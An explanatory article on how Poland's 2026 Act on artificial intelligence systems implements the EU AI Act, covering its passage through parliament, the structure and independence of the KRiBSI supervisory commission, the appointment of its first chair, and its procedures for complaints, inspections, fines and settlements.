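# Poland's Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems, from draft to law

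## What EU law required of Poland and how the bill became law

Poland enforces the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, through its Act of 3 July 2026 on artificial intelligence systems (the Polish Act). The Polish Act creates a supervisory commission, the Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji (Commission for the Development and Safety of AI, or KRiBSI), which can inspect, decide cases and impose fines. The official journal of laws, Dziennik Ustaw (2026), published the text on 27 July as item 1003, under the title *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*. Most of it came into force on 11 August and the rest at the end of October.

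EU law gave every member state until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. Poland's statute took effect a year after that deadline, and its provisions on fines took effect almost fifteen months after it. Most of the delay came before the bill reached parliament.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI mainly by what people use it for, so a technique that carries no obligations in a video game can be heavily regulated in a hiring tool. Article 5 bans a few practices outright, including social scoring and manipulating people in ways likely to cause them serious harm.

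High-risk systems are legal, but they must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight, among other things. A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists existing EU product laws. AI that serves as a safety component of a product covered by those laws, such as a medical device or a lift, is high-risk if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

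Article 50 adds transparency duties. People should know when they are dealing with a machine, and companies whose systems generate synthetic images, sound or text must mark the output. Hardly any duties apply to most other software that uses AI. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models on which chatbots and many other products run. The European Commission enforces that chapter.

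Most duties fall on either providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work. If a software house sells a bank a tool for ranking job applicants, the software house is the provider and the bank that uses it is the deployer. Providers have the heavier duties, and Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers those who sell into the EU wherever they are established.

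### Why a directly applicable regulation needed a Polish statute

An EU regulation binds companies directly, without a national law repeating it. The Polish Act therefore has no chapter on the duties of providers and deployers, and it takes its definitions by cross-reference from Article 3 of the AI Act. However, the regulation could not create a Polish supervisory authority or give it powers under Polish law. In the explanatory memorandum to the bill (the Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*), the government argued that new supervisory powers, a complaints mechanism and a procedure for imposing fines all need a basis in statute under Polish law.

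Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems on the market comply and acts when they do not, and at least one notifying authority, which designates the organisations allowed to certify high-risk systems. Each state must also name a single point of contact for the EU institutions and the public. The authorities must work independently and impartially, and have enough staff who know AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety.

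The Polish government concluded that the minister for digital affairs could not supervise AI, because the AI Act requires the supervisor to be independent of the government administration. It also concluded that no existing Polish body met the requirements. The competition, telecoms and data protection authorities had all recently taken on other large tasks under EU law. Splitting AI supervision among them would have meant paying several times for the same range of expertise, while the offices competed for the same few specialists. The government cited Spain, which had already legislated for a specialised body, as a precedent. The argument about scarce experts is plausible, but creating a new institution requires a longer law and more time than adding a task to an existing one, and Poland had little time.

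### From the first consultation to Sejm print 2443

The Ministry of Digital Affairs held an open pre-consultation on the assumptions of the future law from 2 to 23 April 2024, before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act. According to the Sejm memorandum, the great majority of respondents wanted a new supervisory body. A full draft followed in the autumn. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems was introduced to Sejm (No. 2443)*, an entry in a database of digital legislation, dates the start of the public consultation to 16 October 2024.

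The ministry then revised the text repeatedly. One version is dated 10 February 2025, eight days after the AI Act's first bans began to apply. Another is from September 2025, after the EU deadline had passed. The government adopted the bill in spring 2026. On 9 April, almost eighteen months after the first draft went out for comment, it sent the bill to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, where it became print 2443.

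Part of the delay has a documented explanation, which concerns high-risk systems. The government wanted sectoral regulators, for example in medicine, transport and border protection, to share in supervising them. It first waited for European Commission guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Then the EU began to rewrite the high-risk rules, including their dates. The ministry therefore gave priority to the duties that had taken effect by 2 August 2025 and left the high-risk part to later legislation. This explains why the bill omits that part, but does less to explain why the rest, which did not depend on the guidelines, took until April 2026.

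### Parliament, April to July 2026

Parliament moved faster. The first reading took place on 29 April, and the Sejm referred the bill to its committee on digital affairs, innovation and new technologies, which sent it to a standing subcommittee on AI and the transparency of algorithms. The Sejm's *Sprawozdanie podkomisji* (2026) records subcommittee sittings on 13 and 14 May. The full committee considered the subcommittee's report on 28 May.

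According to the stenographic record of the Sejm (2026), Grzegorz Napieralski of Civic Coalition (KO), the party of Prime Minister Donald Tusk, reported on this work at the second reading on 10 June. Members had tabled 33 amendments in the subcommittee, 13 from KO and 20 from Konfederacja, a right-wing opposition party that campaigns against regulation. All 13 KO amendments passed, as did 6 of Konfederacja's 20. Napieralski's figures for 28 May are inconsistent, since he said that KO tabled 22 amendments and that 24 of them passed. It is clear that three amendments from Law and Justice (PiS), the main opposition party, passed, because the PiS speaker thanked the ministry for supporting them.

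The table sets out the main changes between the bill's arrival in the Sejm and the final text.

| Text | Date | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Government bill, print 2443 | 9 April 2026 | Starting point; sectoral supervision of high-risk systems left for later |
| Committee text, print 2614 | 28 May 2026 | Lower sandbox fees for local governments; a 14-day route to a binding opinion for those leaving the sandbox |
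| Text passed by the Sejm | 11 June 2026 | Additions and rewording in the articles on choosing KRiBSI's leadership; new wording on business secrets in court; a new Article 122a |
| Senate amendments | 25 June 2026 | 25 amendments, many of them editorial; a one-month limit for the Senate's vote on dismissing the chair |
| Final text | 3 July 2026 | Some of the Senate's amendments accepted; 127 articles in ten chapters |

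Seven of the eight parties that spoke on 10 June agreed that Poland needed such a law. KO, the Polish People's Party (PSL), the Left, Centrum and Poland 2050 declared support. Poland 2050's speaker, Piotr Górnikiewicz, liked that there would be one strong regulator rather than several, and that companies would know their legal position before investing. Joanna Wicha, for the Left, began with the Australian benefits system that had wrongly accused people of owing money to the state, and insisted that a human being must remain responsible for a decision.

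PiS called the bill very important but criticized it. Piotr Uściński said it had no safeguards against corruption in settlements, in which a company corrects a breach in return for a lower penalty. He also objected that the bill left out high-risk systems. He was most worried about political appointments, and PiS put forward two minority motions on how to choose KRiBSI's chair and deputies.

Konfederacja also accepted the need for a law but considered this one excessive. Bartłomiej Pejo, who chaired the committee, reminded the government of its promise to add nothing to what EU law requires, and tabled 13 further amendments. Only the Confederation of the Polish Crown, a small far-right group, rejected the bill altogether. Its speaker, Włodzimierz Skalik, called KRiBSI another bureaucratic colossus at the taxpayer's expense.

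As Uściński and Adam Dziedzic of the PSL correctly understood, the bill was a first stage, and the arrangements for supervising high-risk systems would need another law. In the debate, Wicha praised the bill's mechanisms for controlling high-risk systems, and a later speaker, Paweł Bliźniuk, also presented it as protection against them in particular, but the government's memorandum contradicts both.

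The committee considered the new amendments the same day, as the Sejm's *Dodatkowe sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026) records, and the Sejm voted on 11 June. Both PiS motions failed, by 204 votes to 227 and by 205 to 227, according to that day's record of the Sejm (2026). A different rewording of the clause on choosing the deputies passed with 410 votes, and one amendment to Article 62 passed with all 440. Most other opposition amendments failed by around 200 votes to around 230.

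The whole bill then passed by 421 votes to 3, with 18 abstentions. The government side had only about 230 votes on contested points, so most of the opposition must have voted for the bill even after failing to amend it.

The Senate, the upper house, adopted its 25 amendments on 25 June. The first amendments listed in the Senat's *Uchwała w sprawie ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) delete a word or correct the grammar. According to the Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii o uchwale Senatu* (2026), the Sejm committee met on 2 July to consider the amendments and noted that 13 could be voted on together. On 3 July the Sejm accepted some of the amendments and rejected others, which completed the parliamentary stage, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliament adopted Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The bill had taken just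 over nine weeks from first reading to final vote. President Karol Nawrocki signed the Act later in July.

### What the missed deadline meant

By the June debate, the AI Act's rules were already binding in Poland, but Poles had nobody to complain to. The MP Patryk Gabriel pointed out this gap during the debate, though he overstated it by saying that algorithms were operating in a legal vacuum.

The bans in Article 5 had applied since 2 February 2025, as had the Article 4 duty on providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understand the AI they work with. From 2 August 2025 the AI Act also provided for national fines for prohibited practices. A Polish company that ran a banned system in the autumn of 2025 was breaking the law, but under the AI Act no Polish authority could order it to stop, fine it or receive a complaint against it. Authorities kept their other powers, so the data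 protection office could still act where personal data were involved. Poland had no powers to enforce the bans under the AI Act until the end of October 2026, nearly 21 months after they began to apply.

The gap was narrower for general-purpose models, whose providers answer to the European Commission. It was wider for organisations that wanted to certify AI systems, because they had no notifying authority to apply to. The gap grew in August 2026, when the transparency duties of Article 50 began to apply almost three months before Poland's inspection powers were due to start.

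Germany was also late. Its parliament passed its implementing law on 11 June 2026, the same day as the Sejm vote (Digital Policy Alert, *Federal Parliament adopted Act for the implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). EU legislators treated lateness as a general problem. They amended the AI Act on a proposal from the European Commission, citing the delay in setting up national authorities as one of their reasons. The recitals that give those reasons do not single out any country.

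### How the digital omnibus moved the AI Act's dates

The amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the digital omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The Polish Act was also published on 27 July.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) mainly postpones the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to recital 40, technical standards, guidance and the national authorities were all late, and keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. A type of high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before its date may stay on sale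 without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| National authorities and fines | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except for marking synthetic content |
| Marking by generators on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
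| New bans on intimate and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one national regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027, under the provisional deal of May 2026 |

The evidence for the sandbox date is weaker than for the other dates. It comes from Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update*, which describes the provisional agreement of 7 May 2026. The recitals of the adopted regulation discuss other aspects of these supervised test programmes, such as cooperation between countries and a new EU-level sandbox.

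The omnibus also bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material because their providers have not taken reasonable precautions. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the starting date for these bans and for the marking of synthetic content by older generators. These are the first duties under the AI Act to begin after Poland's enforcement powers took effect. The omnibus softened the duty on staff knowledge, so organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, whereas before they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

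Another change may matter more to KRiBSI than the dates. The European Commission's AI Office now has exclusive competence over an AI system if the same company, or companies in the same group, develop both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervision. The Commission also takes over supervision of AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Many of the best-known chatbots will presumably fall into one of these two categories.

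Polish organisations that only use such systems remain under national supervision. KRiBSI can ask the AI Office to act against the provider, and the Office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't.

### When the Polish Act took effect

Article 127 of the Polish Act brought the law into force in three steps. From 28 July 2026, the day after publication, the minister for digital affairs had to start preparing the ministry unit that serves KRiBSI. Most of the Act took effect on 11 August, once 14 days had passed since publication: the general provisions, the organisation of KRiBSI, and the rules on the notifying authority and the regulatory sandbox.

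The provisions that affect companies most took effect three months after publication, which by ordinary counting means 28 October 2026. They are Articles 8 to 18, on KRiBSI's binding opinions and general explanations, and the chapters on inspections, proceedings and penalties. The amendments to other statutes, including the new court procedure for appeals, took effect on the same day.

The text in Dziennik Ustaw set separate deadlines for staffing the institution. The Sejm had two months from 11 August to appoint the chair with the Senate's consent, and the chair had three months from the same date, until 11 November, to call the first meeting. The power to fine could therefore be in force for two weeks before the people who would use it had to meet.

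## The commission that supervises AI systems

KRiBSI has seven members. Parliament chooses its chair, and four existing regulators name one member each. The commission has no employees of its own, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs provides its staff and money. The main doubt about this design is whether a commission that depends on a ministry can supervise AI independently, including the AI that the government uses.

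### Who does what

Under the Act as published in Dziennik Ustaw, KRiBSI is Poland's market surveillance authority for AI systems and its single point of contact. It inspects, decides cases, explains the law and runs the regulatory sandbox. Its other tasks include educating the public and publishing examples of good practice by 31 March each year. Ministers must send it their draft laws and policies on AI for comment.

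PIIT, the Polish chamber of IT and telecoms companies, doubted that the softer tasks would matter much. Its *Stanowisko nt Rezultatu konsultacji ustawy o systemach AI* (2025) welcomed some changes to the June 2025 draft, but complained that the bill promised to support AI development and in practice concentrated on supervision and enforcement. The final Act is still mostly about enforcement, though companies can benefit from the sandbox and the binding opinions.

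The minister for digital affairs is the notifying authority. An organisation that wants to certify high-risk systems normally obtains accreditation from the Polish Centre for Accreditation and then applies to the minister, who designates it. The centre must tell the minister within 14 days when it grants, changes, suspends or withdraws an accreditation.

The government argued in its memorandum to the Sejm that the minister lacked the independence to supervise AI. Article 70 of the AI Act also requires notifying authorities to be independent, so the same argument seems to count against the minister as notifying authority. This has little practical effect for now, since the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

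Article 20 of the Polish Act lists the bodies with which KRiBSI must cooperate. The table shows the main ones.

| Body | Subject of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Financial Supervision Authority (KNF) | AI in regulated financial institutions |
| Competition and consumer office (UOKiK), other product regulators, customs | AI in products that they already supervise |
| Data protection authority (UODO) | Personal data in the regulatory sandbox |
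| Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | Duties under EU law and the protection of those rights |
| Government cybersecurity plenipotentiary and national incident response teams | Information needed to respond to incidents |
| National Broadcasting Council (KRRiT) | AI-generated images, sound and video in broadcasting and on video platforms |
| Medicines office and chief pharmaceutical inspector | Medical products, illegal trade in medicines, medicine supplies |
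| Prosecutor General | AI in the prosecution of offenders |

KRiBSI's chair decides which public bodies to list as protecting fundamental rights, and must publish the list and keep it up to date.

### Where KRiBSI's reach ends

The Polish Act does not apply to national defence or to the work of the special services, which include civilian and military intelligence. The prime minister, or the minister who coordinates the services if there is one, is in charge of them and also checks how they use AI. The Act gives no independent body that task, but it requires the Internal Security Agency and the Intelligence Agency to include a separate part on AI in their activity reports.

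The Act also does not apply to people who use AI only for private purposes, or to scientific research and development unless researchers test a system in real-world conditions.

The EU's AI Act gives the main powers over providers of general-purpose models to the European Commission, and KRiBSI mostly cooperates with those providers. Article 3 of the Polish Act extends the rules on AI systems to these models unless the Act provides otherwise, but Article 1 limits national supervision to what the EU's AI Act allows. A Polish company that builds its own product on another company's model still answers to KRiBSI for that product.

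### Seven members and their votes

The chair and two deputies hold paid posts. KNF, KRRiT and the heads of UOKiK and the telecoms regulator (UKE) name the other four members, who receive travel expenses but no pay. The chair and deputies need a master's degree, a significant record in AI and at least three years in management at organisations working in IT. The Act sets no such requirements for the other four. It also gives them no fixed term, so a regulator can presumably replace its member at any time.

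KRiBSI decides by simple majority in an open vote, with at least five members present. The chair's vote breaks ties. The regulators' four members can outvote the chair and deputies only if all four attend and vote together. If one is absent, a vote split between the two groups is tied three to three, and the chair's side wins. If two are absent, the chair and deputies have a three-to-two majority.

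It therefore matters who picks the deputies. Under the 2024 draft, the prime minister would appoint them from candidates named by the chair. Two Polish civil society organisations, Centrum Cyfrowe and Fundacja Instrat, objected in their *Stanowisko ws. projektu Ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024). They feared that interest groups would gain influence and that the posts would go to people close to the chair. They wanted the Social Council, KRiBSI's advisory body, to recommend the candidates or at least comment on them.

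The final Act removes the prime minister from the appointment process and requires an open competition. A five-member panel assesses the applicants and presents up to three candidates, and the chair appoints from among them. The chair names two panel members, including the panel's head. The Social Council, the head of UODO and the president of the Polish Academy of Sciences each name one. This gives the critics part of what they wanted, but if the panel decides by majority, the chair's preferred candidate needs only one vote beyond those of the chair's two nominees.

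No body that protects fundamental rights has a seat on KRiBSI. UODO can issue opinions on personal data in the sandbox and send a delegate to the selection panel, and the Ombudsman can propose candidates for the Social Council, but neither votes on cases. This is a weakness because many of the AI Act's bans protect people's rights, while the four regulators with seats mainly supervise markets.

### Appointing and removing the chair

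The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent, and nobody may serve more than two terms. If the Senate doesn't decide within a month, it is considered to have consented.

Dismissal also takes both chambers, and only on grounds listed in Article 30:

- a final conviction for an intentional crime
- a court ban on holding senior public posts
- a breach of the conflict-of-interest rules
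- resignation
- loss of Polish citizenship
- an illness of more than three months that leaves the chair unable to do the job

The listed grounds for removing KRiBSI's chair do not include poor performance or political disagreement, so a new parliamentary majority cannot lawfully remove a chair just because it dislikes the commission's decisions.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules bar the chair and deputies from belonging to a political party or trade union and from taking any other job except in universities and research. KRiBSI's members and the ministry employees who work for it may not own shares in supervised companies, sit on their boards or work for them. Since any company that uses AI in its business can fall under supervision, the ban on shares could cover a large part of the stock market if KRiBSI reads it literally.

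These rules are harder to enforce against the chair, because only the Social Council can ask the Sejm to dismiss the chair for breaking them. The Council's members are selected by KRiBSI, which the chair heads.

If a chair dies or loses the post early, the minister for digital affairs decides which deputy takes over until parliament appoints a successor. This is another weak point, because a member of the government chooses the acting head of an independent regulator, although parliament controls how long the deputy serves.

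### The Social Council

KRiBSI selects the 9 to 15 members of the Social Council for two-year terms. Candidates can come from the Ombudsman, the ombudsmen for children, patients and small businesses, the chief labour inspector, local government, business chambers, employers, trade unions, universities, and foundations and associations in fields such as human rights and digital education. They need knowledge and experience of AI, which can be legal as well as technical.

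The Council gives opinions at KRiBSI's request or on its own initiative. KRiBSI must publish them but need not follow them. The Council can also pass on requests to open proceedings over a suspected breach. KRiBSI appoints the Council's chair from two candidates proposed by the Council, and adopts its rules of procedure.

Four members of KRiBSI and all members of the Council work without pay. The Polish Chamber of Commerce (KIG) criticized this in its *opinia do ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024), calling it a false economy because people can hardly be expected to give their time and expertise for nothing. The objection is weaker for the four KRiBSI members if they already receive salaries from the regulators that name them. It is stronger for the Council, because a small foundation would find it harder than a large business chamber to spare an expert for two years.

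### Staff and money from the ministry

The ministry's control over staff and money is the strongest reason to doubt KRiBSI's independence. Article 43 makes the ministry responsible for KRiBSI's administration, and the ministry employs the people who prepare cases and carry out inspections. The ministry's director-general handles their employment and must cooperate with KRiBSI's chair in doing so. KRiBSI can authorise these employees to perform most of its tasks, but not to issue decisions in cases. KRiBSI's building address, ul. Królewska 27 in Warsaw, is also on the ministry's letterhead (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, 2026).

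The government has consistently described KRiBSI as independent, for example in a 2025 answer to an MP that the Sejm published. The Act partly supports this by making the chair, deputy chairs and members independent in their functions, and the ministry's employees independent when they act on KRiBSI's authority.

That protects an inspector from direct orders about a case, but it does not change who decides on the inspector's job and pay. This matters most when the ministry itself is under inspection. Public bodies that use AI are deployers under the AI Act, and this ministry promotes AI across the administration.

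Despite the criticism, the arrangement probably meets the letter of Article 70 of the AI Act. Article 70 requires authorities to be independent and adequately resourced, but it does not require them to have their own employees. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, goes further and entitles data protection authorities to their own staff and a separate budget. In practice, KRiBSI's independence will depend on whether the ministry gives it enough capable staff and does not interfere with their work.

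Money could become a problem sooner. The Act limits spending from the state budget to 9.30 million zł in 2026 and 23.74 million zł (between €5 million and €6 million) in 2027, the first full year. The limit then rises to 29.68 million zł in 2035, and the ten-year total is about 248 million zł. These amounts cover all the Act's costs to the state budget.

The spending limit grows by less than 2 per cent between 2027 and 2028, just as the rules for most high-risk systems begin to apply, and by about 3 per cent a year after that. These increases will cover inflation at best. Unless the later law on high-risk supervision provides more money, KRiBSI will have to do much more work with the same budget. The minister monitors the spending, and if it is at risk of exceeding the limit, KRiBSI's chair has to make cuts.

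The Act sets no number of posts. If the chair's yearly review finds that KRiBSI lacks the resources Article 70 requires, the minister must act, but the spending limit restricts what the minister can do.

### The choice of the first chair

Parliament had until 11 October 2026 to appoint the commission's first chair. On 4 September the Sejm changed its rules so that its Marshal (speaker) or a group of 35 MPs could nominate candidates, according to *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?* (Łozińska, 2026).

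Civil society organisations worried that the commission's chair would be chosen behind closed doors. On 10 September, Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog's *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026) called on the Marshals of both chambers, on behalf of 22 organisations, to publish the list of candidates and hold a public hearing. The next day, Łozińska's *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* (2026) reported that a hearing would take place and that there was one candidate so far, Pamela Krzypkowska, deputy director of the GovTech department at the Ministry of Digital Affairs. She was still the only candidate on 17 September, according to WirtualneMedia.pl's *To jedyna kandydatka na szefową komisji ds. AI. Pracowała m.in. w Microsofcie* (2026).

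The hearing the organisations had sought took place in the Senate on 15 September, but Krzypkowska was the only candidate, so the public could not compare her with anyone else. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026), the organisations asked her about the regulator's independence, support for businesses and the safety of users, including during elections. She said KRiBSI would enforce the law but also help companies apply it, and named four pillars: legal certainty, support for innovation, education and cooperation.

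The Sejm appointed Pamela Krzypkowska to head the commission on 18 September by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm powołał Pamelę Krzypkowską na szefową Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026). The government side did not have that many votes, so some of the opposition must have backed her, though far fewer than had voted for the Act. The Senate consented on 24 September, and the Marshal of the Sejm handed her the appointment on 2 October, according to WirtualneMedia.pl's *Była szefowa "Wiadomości" z KRRiT trafi do nowej państwowej komisji ds. AI* (2026).

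Krzypkowska studied mathematics, information science and philosophy, worked at Microsoft, and later headed the ministry's research and innovation department. There she was responsible for PLLuM, the Polish state's language model, and for building two AI computing centres. She also helped write the national AI policy.

The same record again raises the question of independence, because KRiBSI may one day have to inspect systems she helped introduce. On the day of the Senate vote, she stressed that she would be independent of the ministry, according to Bankier.pl's *Polska ma "szeryfa" od AI. Senat zatwierdził szefową nowego urzędu* (2026).

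She called regulatory sandboxes a priority and wanted the first inspections to cover banned systems that assess emotions at work, tools that create child sexual abuse material, and "undressing" apps. During the Sejm's proceedings, she added the labelling of deepfakes. All of these concern rules that already apply or, like the new bans on intimate and abuse material, take effect on 2 December 2026.

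The commission's head said in an interview with Rzeczpospolita (*Szefowa Komisji ds. AI*, 2026) that she would concentrate on present risks, such as AI that decides whether someone gets a job, rather than hypothetical future ones. KRiBSI will have to wait to deal with most such hiring cases, since recruitment systems fall under the postponed high-risk rules.

### Starting without deputies

When Krzypkowska took office, KRiBSI had no deputies and no Social Council. The quorum of five does not shrink when posts are vacant, so a valid vote required her and all four of the regulators' members. KRRiT named Marzena Paczuska as its member on 19 October. She sits on the broadcasting council and once headed the main news programme on public television.

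The deputies could not be chosen first either, because the panel that selects them needs a delegate from the Social Council, and only KRiBSI can choose the Council. The regulators must therefore name their members first, and those five then meet and select the Council. The Council sends a delegate to the panel, which selects the deputies. Applicants for the deputy posts must have at least 21 days to apply.

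KRiBSI followed this order. At her hearing, Krzypkowska had promised to open recruitment for the Council at the first meeting. By 2 November, KRiBSI had announced on its website that the first meeting had taken place, at least nine days before the legal deadline, and that the call for Council members was open. If KRiBSI passed any resolutions at that meeting, all five members must have taken part.

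The deputies will probably not take office before early 2027. Until they do, one missing member is enough to prevent a decision, although members can meet online or vote by correspondence. Conflicts of interest are harder to work around, because a member who has to step aside from a case could leave KRiBSI without a quorum while its powers to inspect and fine are already in force.

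## Complaints, inspections, decisions and fines

Since late October 2026, anyone has been able to complain to KRiBSI about an AI system, and KRiBSI has been able to carry out inspections, give orders and impose fines. Under the Polish Act, companies have several chances to correct a breach and pay a smaller fine. Complainants have much less influence than companies because they do not become parties to the case.

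### Complaints

Any person, company or other organisation can complain, and the text in Dziennik Ustaw does not require them to have suffered harm. A complaint must name or describe the system, set out the facts and explain why the complainant thinks someone has broken the AI Act or the Polish Act. If possible, it should identify whoever is responsible. Complainants file electronically, or on paper if they cannot.

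Nasz Dziennik's *Od środy można składać skargi na działanie systemów AI* (2026) gave a threat to safety and a wrong decision by a system as examples of what people might complain about. The second example could raise false hopes, because a wrong decision is not in itself a breach of the AI Act. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a recruitment tool must point to a rule that the provider or the employer broke, and most of the rules for such tools do not apply yet.

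If KRiBSI thinks a breach may have occurred, it opens proceedings on its own initiative. Under Article 60, only those it opens proceedings against are parties to the case, so the complainant does not have a party's rights to see the file, comment on the evidence or appeal. The provisions on complaints also set no deadline for dealing with them and do not require KRiBSI to tell complainants the result.

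Under the GDPR, people can go to court if a data protection authority fails to handle their complaint. The Polish Act offers no equivalent, which is a real weakness. A small regulator has reason to fear hundreds of lawsuits from dissatisfied complainants, but requiring it to reply to complaints by a deadline would have added little to its work.

Complainants can seek support from KRiBSI's members, the Social Council or the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, since they can all formally request proceedings. Poland's Code of Administrative Procedure, which fills the gaps in the Act, also allows social organisations to ask to join other people's cases, but it is unclear whether KRiBSI will admit them.

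### Inspections

KRiBSI inspects according to a plan it approves, in response to information it receives, or as part of general monitoring. Ministry employees carry out the inspections, and the chair signs each authorisation. Inspectors must declare that nobody close to them runs or works for a business KRiBSI is likely to inspect.

An inspection can start seven days after the company receives notice, and normally takes place remotely. KRiBSI can order a visit or skip the notice if it reasonably suspects harm to life, health, safety or fundamental rights, or thinks such harm is significantly likely. Most of the AI Act's bans protect fundamental rights, so KRiBSI should be able to justify surprise visits in many cases involving banned practices.

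Inspectors can demand documents, emails, devices and access to computer systems if they relate to the subject of the inspection. This includes the company's data on another firm's cloud servers, if the company can access it. Inspectors may copy material, record the inspection and ask for explanations. According to the government's memorandum to the Sejm, they could ask a company to explain how a system works or to prepare an analysis of it.

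In specially justified cases KRiBSI can ask the police to keep order, or ask institutes under the digital affairs minister for technical help. One of these is NASK, a state research institute for computer networks. Each request costs KRiBSI only 1.5 per cent of an average monthly wage, but the institutes' help makes it even more dependent on the ministry. KRiBSI must request help at least three days before the inspection, even in urgent cases, which limits how quickly it can arrive with the police.

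A company's communications with a lawyer about its defence in the inspection are specially protected. If the company claims this protection, the inspector may check only basic details, such as the author, addressee, subject and date. An inspector who doubts the claim sends the document to the Court of Competition and Consumer Protection (the competition court), part of the Warsaw Regional Court. The court has a month to decide, and the company must prove that the protection applies.

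After the inspection, the company has 14 days to sign the inspector's report or object to it. If the report lists irregularities, KRiBSI issues recommendations and normally gives the company at least 30 days to carry them out. The deadline can be shorter if the company agrees or has committed the same breaches before. If the company does not correct the irregularities, or does not report back, KRiBSI may open proceedings.

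According to the government's memorandum, KRiBSI may issue recommendations only for minor breaches and must open proceedings over serious ones. The Act does not make this distinction, so KRiBSI will have to decide which breaches are serious.

### Warnings and decisions

Proceedings may last no more than six months from the day the party receives notice of them. During that time KRiBSI can issue a warning if it reasonably suspects a breach. The warning sets out how the party can return to compliance, for example by blocking access to a system, repairing it or informing the people it affects. The party has 21 days to report what it has done.

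If a party ignores a warning, KRiBSI can order it to inform its users, staff or business partners, can alert other authorities in Poland and the EU, and can publish the fact that the party ignored the warning. A fine is not automatic. For a company that sells to banks or hospitals, the publicity could be worse than a modest fine, but an obscure app developer may not care.

If KRiBSI finds a breach and there is no settlement, it issues a decision ordering the party to remove the effects of the breach within 14 days. It must take prompt compliance into account when deciding on a fine. Fourteen days is enough to switch off a chatbot or add a missing label, but probably not to retrain a model or trace everyone a system has wrongly assessed.

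KRiBSI has a faster procedure for dangerous systems. If it has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it opens proceedings that may last no more than seven days. If it finds a direct risk, it can order the operator, with immediate effect, to stop using the system or withdraw it from the market. Acting this quickly may be hard while one absent member can block a vote.

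### How large a fine can be

Article 104 of the Polish Act takes the amounts of fines from the AI Act, whose Article 99 sets three ceilings, each with a fixed amount and a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year.

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited AI practice | €35 million | 7% |
| Breaking other listed duties, including transparency under Article 50 | €15 million | 3% |
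| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company, and the lower for small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups. A small firm with a turnover of €20 million can therefore be fined at most €1.4 million for a prohibited practice.

The Polish Act allows fines only in the cases that the AI Act specifies. Those cases do not include neglecting the duty to support staff's AI literacy, so KRiBSI presumably cannot fine anyone for it.

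KRiBSI converts the ceilings into złoty at the National Bank of Poland's average rate on 28 January of the year in question. It must weigh the factors in Article 99 and discuss them in its reasons. These include the gravity and length of the breach, the degree of fault and any earlier breaches. A company has 14 days to supply the financial data KRiBSI needs to calculate a fine. If the company does not supply the data, KRiBSI makes its own estimate.

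The Act also prevents authorities from using a general rule of Polish law that lets them give a caution instead of a fine when a breach is trivial. A settlement is therefore the clearest way to avoid paying anything.

### Settlements

In a settlement (*układ*), a party admits the facts and accepts a fine, which KRiBSI can reduce by 20 to 70 per cent. The party must already have ended the breach and must disclose everything relevant, including who else took part. In extraordinary circumstances, for instance if the party has removed the effects of the breach, KRiBSI can waive the fine.

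The discount rises to between 30 and 90 per cent for companies that report themselves. To qualify, a company must stop the breach before approaching KRiBSI, and KRiBSI must open the case because of the information the company provides.

Either side can propose a settlement. The party has 14 days to state that it wants one, and the two sides have up to a month to conclude it, a period KRiBSI can extend by up to three months. This time does not count towards the six-month limit. If the talks fail, KRiBSI cannot use what the party newly revealed in its statements as evidence against it.

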